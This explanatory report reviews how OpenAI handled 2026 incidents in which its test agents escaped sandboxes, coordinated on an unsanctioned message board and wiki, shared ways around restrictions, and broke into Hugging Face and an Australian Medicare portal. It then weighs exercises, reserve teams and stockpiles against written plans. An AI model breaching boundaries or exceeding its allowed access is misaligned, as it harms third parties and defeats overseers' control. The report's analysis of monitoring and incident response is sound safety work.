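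OpenAI already had a plan for such events. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, summarizes the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan (OpenAI, 2026). When someone notices a possible incident, staff should decide whether it qualifies as one, rate its severity and notify the right teams. They should then investigate, contain the problem and consider whether to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents.

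OpenAI's August 26 technical report describes several earlier chances to act. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.

On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a server that supplied software to the test environment. The responders took the server offline, replaced it, and reported the flaw to the company that made the software. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

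The June alert came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's main problem was deciding what the warnings meant. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. In July, the responders did what a security team would normally do about a flaw in a server. But the new tests gave agents the same reason to look for a way out, and the agents found another flaw.

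In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills might get past the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it. It promised safeguards against this for "large-scale internal deployment" of models at the High level, but it is unclear whether it counted a test as a deployment. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI has released and only in some cases to internal ones. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The plans addressed this kind of danger fairly well, but they may not have covered the setting in which it arose.

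### From detection to disclosure

The last column compares each step with the public summary of OpenAI's incident plan, since the plan itself is not public.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Written or improvised? |
|---|---|---|
| July 13 | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | Unknown |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, without knowing whose agents were responsible | Unknown |
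| July 19 | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | The plan covers containment, but OpenAI lacked a tool for halting such tests across the company |
| July 20 | OpenAI found the connection, told Hugging Face and blocked the test | The plan covers contact with outsiders |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public | The plan leaves this to judgement |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved | Probably improvised, since OpenAI later set out to clarify who can make such decisions |
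| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report | The plan allows for a review afterwards |

The two companies worked out that OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in partly by sharing what each had found. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion before anyone knew that another AI company was responsible.

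A step that matches the plan is weak evidence that anyone used it, because experienced security staff would isolate a compromised server and call the victim without consulting a plan. OpenAI does not attribute any step in its timeline to the incident plan, so the public record does not show whether anyone consulted it on June 27, when it might have mattered most, or on July 19.

The independent investigation does not settle the question either. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied how the agents behaved and reasoned, and covered how OpenAI's staff made decisions in less detail. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) notes that the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and that the company could redact non-public information. It also notes that the fullest records remain sealed and that OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model. That was a sensible way to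 contain the model, but it leaves outsiders with less to examine.

### Slower disclosures

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. It was slower in two other cases. In one, starting in May, its agents made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German programming wiki, where they shared answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5, after Reuters reported it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters also reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The European code that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki edits do not clearly fall into either category.

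The other case involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents accessed it in June, OpenAI discovered this in August, and it notified the Australian government on September 10, at least ten weeks after the access. Part of that delay occurred because OpenAI failed to detect the access sooner, which isn't evidence that anyone ignored a plan. But OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to notify the government, depending on when in August it made the discovery.

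OpenAI may have spent some of that time confirming what the agents had done. The European code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, though it does not cover notices to Australia and this access might not have counted as serious. In the public summary of its plan, OpenAI promises to meet any legal deadline but sets none of its own, so it could have waited the full 40 days without violating that summary. The public record does not show which procedure, if any, its staff were following.

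Anthropic had trouble with its tests too, disclosing on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On August 31 it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It is unclear whether a written rule required the halt. Stopping these tests is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping development, so the halt is little evidence of whether Anthropic would pause a promising model. The halt also carries a safety risk, because the company learns less about what its models can do while the tests are off.

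### What the companies have rewritten

OpenAI has been adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its incident plan. Certain behaviours, such as trying to cross a security boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission, will trigger a response matched to their severity. OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

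One of OpenAI's new rules addresses the mistake of June 27, when staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. When automated monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

That is a sensible default if pauses do little harm. As an invented example, suppose pausing a test unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and letting a real escape continue does 50. Pausing is then better whenever the chance of a real escape is above about 2%. But if the monitors raise hundreds of false alarms a week, tired staff may start dismissing them within minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

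OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, though it is easier to design monitoring that would have caught a past incident than to catch the next one. An earlier alert might not have been enough without the new rule, because staff had received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test run.

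Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and has studied communication in disasters, thinks it will not be enough for each company to write its own rules. Most of his paper compares the agents' behaviour with how people behave when cut off from their usual means of communication. He also argues that the responsible organisations failed to coordinate, and that AI developers, cloud providers and regulators still lack an agreed procedure. He wants them to write one together that defines a reportable incident, requires them to preserve evidence, and sets terms for independent investigators to see it.

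Simon's precedent is a joint procedure for using social media in emergencies, which Israeli and Jordanian responders developed around a simulated earthquake. In a related exercise, a team that used social media found 95.45% of the simulated casualties, compared with 86.36% for a team that did not. Those percentages are consistent with 21 and 19 people out of 22, so the difference may have been only two people. The exercise also tested the use of social media, not the value of an agreed procedure. Simon's argument has better support from the incidents themselves, because OpenAI acknowledged in September that no agreed standard covered the disclosure of such behaviour.

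On September 16, six days after it notified Australia, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Simon objects that one company's framework does not bind the other organisations that an incident affects. Hugging Face, for instance, had to investigate an attack by another company's agents without an agreed way to ask the AI developers whether the agents were theirs.

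## Would response teams, exercises or stockpiles do more than a written plan?

OpenAI had a written incident plan in June 2026, but its on-call staff still let a hacking test continue after an alert. Instead of documents, a company or government preparing for the next crisis could spend its money on rehearsals, an on-call response team, or supplies and factories held in reserve.

The costs of these options vary widely. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put the cost of analysing one AI scenario at about $16,000, a month's pay for two people. Sentinel, a small group that watches for global catastrophes, budgeted $45,000 for three emergency drills. A government exercise the size of the UK's Cygnus, with 950 people over three days, would use about $1.1 million of staff time if each person's day cost $400. The US stockpile of medical supplies cost roughly half a billion dollars a year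 in the 2010s.

### Do exercises change what people do?

Exercises let people practise a response and organisers look for faults in the plan. Tabletop exercises are cheap to run. In an operation-based exercise, people carry out their tasks, usually in real time.

Researchers often judge training at four levels: whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they later behaved differently, and whether results improved. Much of the evidence on emergency exercises covers only the first two levels and relies on participants' ratings of themselves. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* (2020) includes an American study in which participants' average rating of their own skills rose from 2.2 to 4.0 after training, on a five-point scale. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues,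 2025) calls the effect of exercises on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research".

The effect of exercises is hard to study because few organisations face a disaster soon after rehearsing for one. Hospitals in Manchester had rehearsed two months before May 22, 2017, when a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena and left another 116 needing medical treatment. In two exercises, the local health services had tried out a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff dealt in real time with 187 casualties from a simulated attack on the airport.

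For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. They made 18 comparisons between workers who had taken part in an exercise and those who had not, covering training, performance, communication and equipment. The only statistically significant difference was that the exercise group felt better prepared by their training. The two groups rated their performance about equally, and roughly nine in ten people in each had been clear about their role.

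Exercises may therefore make people more confident without making them better at the job. But interviews with 21 of the responders point to benefits that a comparison between individuals would miss. The casualty plan was still unfinished in May, and one responder said officials would not have used it that night without the confidence they gained from Socrates. Because the plan gave each hospital a set number of patients, ambulance controllers did not have to phone around for space. Staff had also fixed blood supply problems the exercise had exposed. These changes helped everyone on duty, including people who had attended neither exercise.

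Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings by calling them "strong objective evidence". The findings rely on responders' own accounts, and some of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped to test the plan. Still, a repaired blood supply is more convincing evidence than a general feeling of readiness.

The survey also seems to favour operation-based exercises. Of the 28 Socrates participants, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 Elsa participants. But the two exercises attracted people with different jobs. The gap was smaller among the eight people who attended both, of whom five said Socrates had made a difference and three said Elsa had.

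### When nobody fixes the problem

Greater Manchester's police had rehearsed too, holding more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the bombing. One, Winchester Accord in May 2016, simulated a terrorist attack on a shopping centre. But after the bombing, firefighters arrived an hour and a half late. The force duty officer, who runs the first stage of the police response, had more to do than one person could manage, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*.

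Both problems came back a year later. Within 26 minutes of the bombing, people were struggling to reach the duty officer by phone. A lawyer for bereaved families said that firefighters took more than two hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*. The duty officer denied that he had been overwhelmed, but the head of the public inquiry, Sir John Saunders, ruled that he "simply had too much to do". In a 2022 statement, the chief constable of Greater Manchester Police admitted that the force had not acted on what it learned from earlier exercises.

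The hospitals fixed some of their problems within two months, while the police left a known problem unfixed for a year, perhaps partly because the hospitals' problems were easier. One health worker called theirs "easy to fix niggles", whereas relieving the duty officer meant reorganising a control room. But according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the inquiry also found that some agencies had no system for making sure staff learned from exercises.

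Reviews written after exercises and real emergencies are meant to help organizations learn from them. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* (2019) finds that organizations are more likely to learn when the reviews include a wide range of people and look for root causes. Fear of legal liability and of the political reaction can hinder that learning.

Exercises can also be too easy. *Emergency planning and management in health care* (2013) warns that they tend to rehearse expected events that go to plan. An organisation that passes them may learn only that it can handle the crises it already expects.

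### Do the leaders take part?

We can learn little from the Manchester survey about the people who make the biggest decisions, because only one of the 36 respondents who had attended an exercise had a strategic role in the response. American presidents have mostly sent stand-ins to nuclear exercises.

Leaders of AI companies have taken part in at least one crisis exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) opens with a letter from its chief executive about a July exercise in the Rocky Mountains, which brought together AI lab leaders and former senior government officials. The chief executive writes that it "was not going well" and that the industry participants kept looking to the government side. Company leaders are better off learning this in a rehearsal than in a crisis. But serving officials would make the decisions in a real crisis, and an exercise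 with former officials gives them no practice.

### A team on call

A few weeks of work during a crisis can matter more than years of ordinary work. It is hard to know years ahead which actions will help. Once a crisis has begun, people can see the problem, money is easier to find and leaders are making decisions about it, so a small group that moves quickly might have unusual influence.

In 2022, members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, used this argument to propose a reserve team called ALERT. Sentinel credits the idea to Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech. The idea grew out of a volunteer forecasting project during Covid-19, whose organisers thought the team would have done much better if it had trained together beforehand.

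ALERT was to have 30 to 50 reservists with varied expertise, each at least 90% likely to be available at two days' notice. A dormant organisation would already have legal registration, some cash and managers on call. Someone would monitor world events for a trigger, and the team would train together for one or two weeks a year. If each of 40 reservists had a 90% chance of being available, about 36 could be expected to respond. That may be optimistic for a large disaster, because doctors and security engineers would also be in demand at their usual jobs.

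ALERT never started. Its funding went to Dendritic, a project on biological risks. The forecaster Nuño Sempere then revived the idea in a cheaper version, which became Sentinel. The old project asked its potential reservists to sign up again on a new form, and most did not.

By August 2024, Sentinel had four forecasters and a reserve team of ten. Its forecasters warned of the Iranian strikes on Israel both a week and a day ahead, and it partly convened the reserve around the strikes, but the team took no action. By November 2025, Sentinel had raised about $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget and had put none of it towards emergency response. It called how it had organised the reserve "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable" and proposed a wider alert system for volunteers instead. Its website now lists a "somewhat inactive emergency response team".

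The forecasters publish a brief every week, which gives them regular practice and something to show donors, while reservists waiting for a global catastrophe have neither. Lifeboat volunteers also wait for emergencies, but they get enough calls to stay in practice. Sentinel sensibly planned for its response team to practise on smaller emergencies, but conceded in its 2024 funding memo that the team was "unproven".

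The memo's main example of success is VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that phoned pharmacies during the pandemic to find out which ones had vaccine, then published the answers. Sentinel believes this saved thousands of lives. But VaccinateCA's founders organised it in the middle of the crisis, so although its success is good evidence that a small group can help, it is weak evidence that anyone needs to keep such a group on standby.

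A government team has more authority than volunteers, but a new administration can disband it. In 2025, the White House pandemic office lost all its inherited staff within months of the change in administration.

### Preparing for scenarios without writing a playbook

Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities considered reserve teams and playbooks for AI crises, but preferred a scenario analysis group to either. She thought that reserve teams had struggled to get started and would find it hard to define what should trigger them to act. She doubted that planners could predict crises and useful actions well enough for playbooks to fit, and thought it would be difficult to get key people to use them.

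Her proposed group would choose events that could change AI policy within about five years, such as a war between the United States and China, or strong evidence that AI would match human abilities within a year. For each event, it would work out the best response for organisations that try to reduce AI risk and ask those organisations what they would actually do. It would then look for gaps that appear in several scenarios. It would also run simulations for the organisations' leaders. No single organisation has much reason to pay for this, because the others would share the benefit.

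Buhl's first objection to playbooks also applies to her proposal, since the group would still have to guess which events matter. The proposal partly avoids the second objection because organisations would act on the advice before the crisis, for instance by starting a research project, rather than having to remember a document under pressure. After about 20 hours of research, she described herself as only "moderately excited" about the idea.

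### Supplies and factories in reserve

A stockpile provides supplies during the time it takes to make or buy more. The US Strategic National Stockpile did this only briefly in 2020 because it held too little protective equipment.

The stockpile's managers had spent most heavily on a different danger, anthrax. The New York Times reported in 2021 that nearly half of the stockpile's budget over the previous decade had gone to anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. No anthrax attack came in those years, but that doesn't prove the vaccine was a bad purchase, since it was insurance against a possible attack. Still, a stockpile depends at least as much as a playbook on which scenarios planners choose, and vaccine is harder to adapt to a different emergency than a written list of questions.

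A modest shift in spending would have helped, within limits. If masks cost $1 each and last five years, spending $50 million a year would keep 250 million in stock. If each of the country's 18 million health workers used one a day, the stock would run out in two weeks. A reserve of that size gives factories time to increase production, so someone still needs to plan how to use those two weeks.

Governments can also reserve factory capacity. In 2012 the US government signed a $163 million contract with Emergent to have a plant in Baltimore ready to make vaccines in a pandemic. When Covid-19 came, workers there contaminated one company's vaccine with an ingredient of another's, which ruined about 15 million doses. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that Emergent had destroyed the equivalent of almost 400 million doses in all. The government had paid for capacity that did not work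 properly at full speed, which is a reason to test reserve factories as well as response teams.

### What a document adds

A document is cheap and can outlast the people who wrote it. The Federal Reserve, for example, still had its 2008 contracts in 2020. The benefit of a rehearsal is lost when the people who attended leave, as happened after the 2017 pandemic exercise. *A Knowledge Management System for health emergencies* describes using reviews of past responses to preserve what responders have learned. But such records help only if new staff know they exist.

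A document can also settle in advance who will do what. Manchester's hospitals accepted their share of patients without negotiating because the numbers were already in the plan. One worker there panicked for a couple of minutes, then found a card listing the role's actions and set up the control room. The worker had also practised, so the card and the training probably both helped.

Exercises therefore look like the best addition to a plan, if somebody fixes the faults they reveal. Stockpiles can provide supplies, which no document can, but only when planners have a good idea of what they will need. The case for a volunteer reserve team is still mostly theoretical.

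### Who should be able to read it?

Publishing a plan lets outsiders check the promises in it and other organisations adapt their own plans to it. It can also show adversaries how the organisation will respond. A terrorist who knows where ambulances will gather could plant a second bomb there. If a company announces that it will act once a model has copied itself onto 1,000 computers, a thief running a stolen copy could stop at 900. An AI system that can search the internet might find the threshold too.

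Buhl lists leaks of sensitive information among the risks of scenario analysis, though she thinks most versions of her project would be fairly safe. It is unclear how often adversaries have exploited published plans. A reasonable compromise is to publish who is in charge and how to report a problem, and to share exact thresholds and locations only with the organisations that need them. Keeping everything secret makes plans harder to check, as when American civilian officials failed to notice that the military had dropped options from the nuclear war plan.

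### Which features have evidence behind them?

The evidence for particular features ranges from randomised trials to one adviser's suggestion.

| Feature | Main support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Short written steps for the first actions | Randomised hospital simulations | Strong, where experts know the right steps |
| A named owner | A survey of hospitals; pandemic plans and lessons that nobody owned | Moderate |
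| Rehearsal by the staff who respond | Manchester's hospitals | Moderate, mostly self-reported |
| Rehearsal by the leaders who decide | Carter's nuclear exercise | Weak, a single case |
| Authority agreed beforehand | Manchester's casualty plan; the Federal Reserve in 2020 | Weak to moderate, from cases |
| Money agreed beforehand | The delay in Congress in 2008 | Weak, from cases |
| An expiry date | The suggestion of a former UK chief scientific adviser | Opinion alone |

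Carter's exercise led officials to simplify the handbook of attack options. That result is a good reason to include leaders in exercises, but it does not show that leaders make better decisions afterwards.

Sentinel wanted a $100,000 emergency fund that it could spend within 24 hours, because it thought even waiting for a bank transfer might take too long. Nobody has tested whether that is true for a group of its size. The argument for setting money aside is stronger for governments, because a legislature can refuse to provide it during a crisis, as the House of Representatives at first did in 2008. Lawmakers can approve a fund in advance and limit what officials may spend it on, but tight limits could make the fund useless in a crisis that nobody foresaw.
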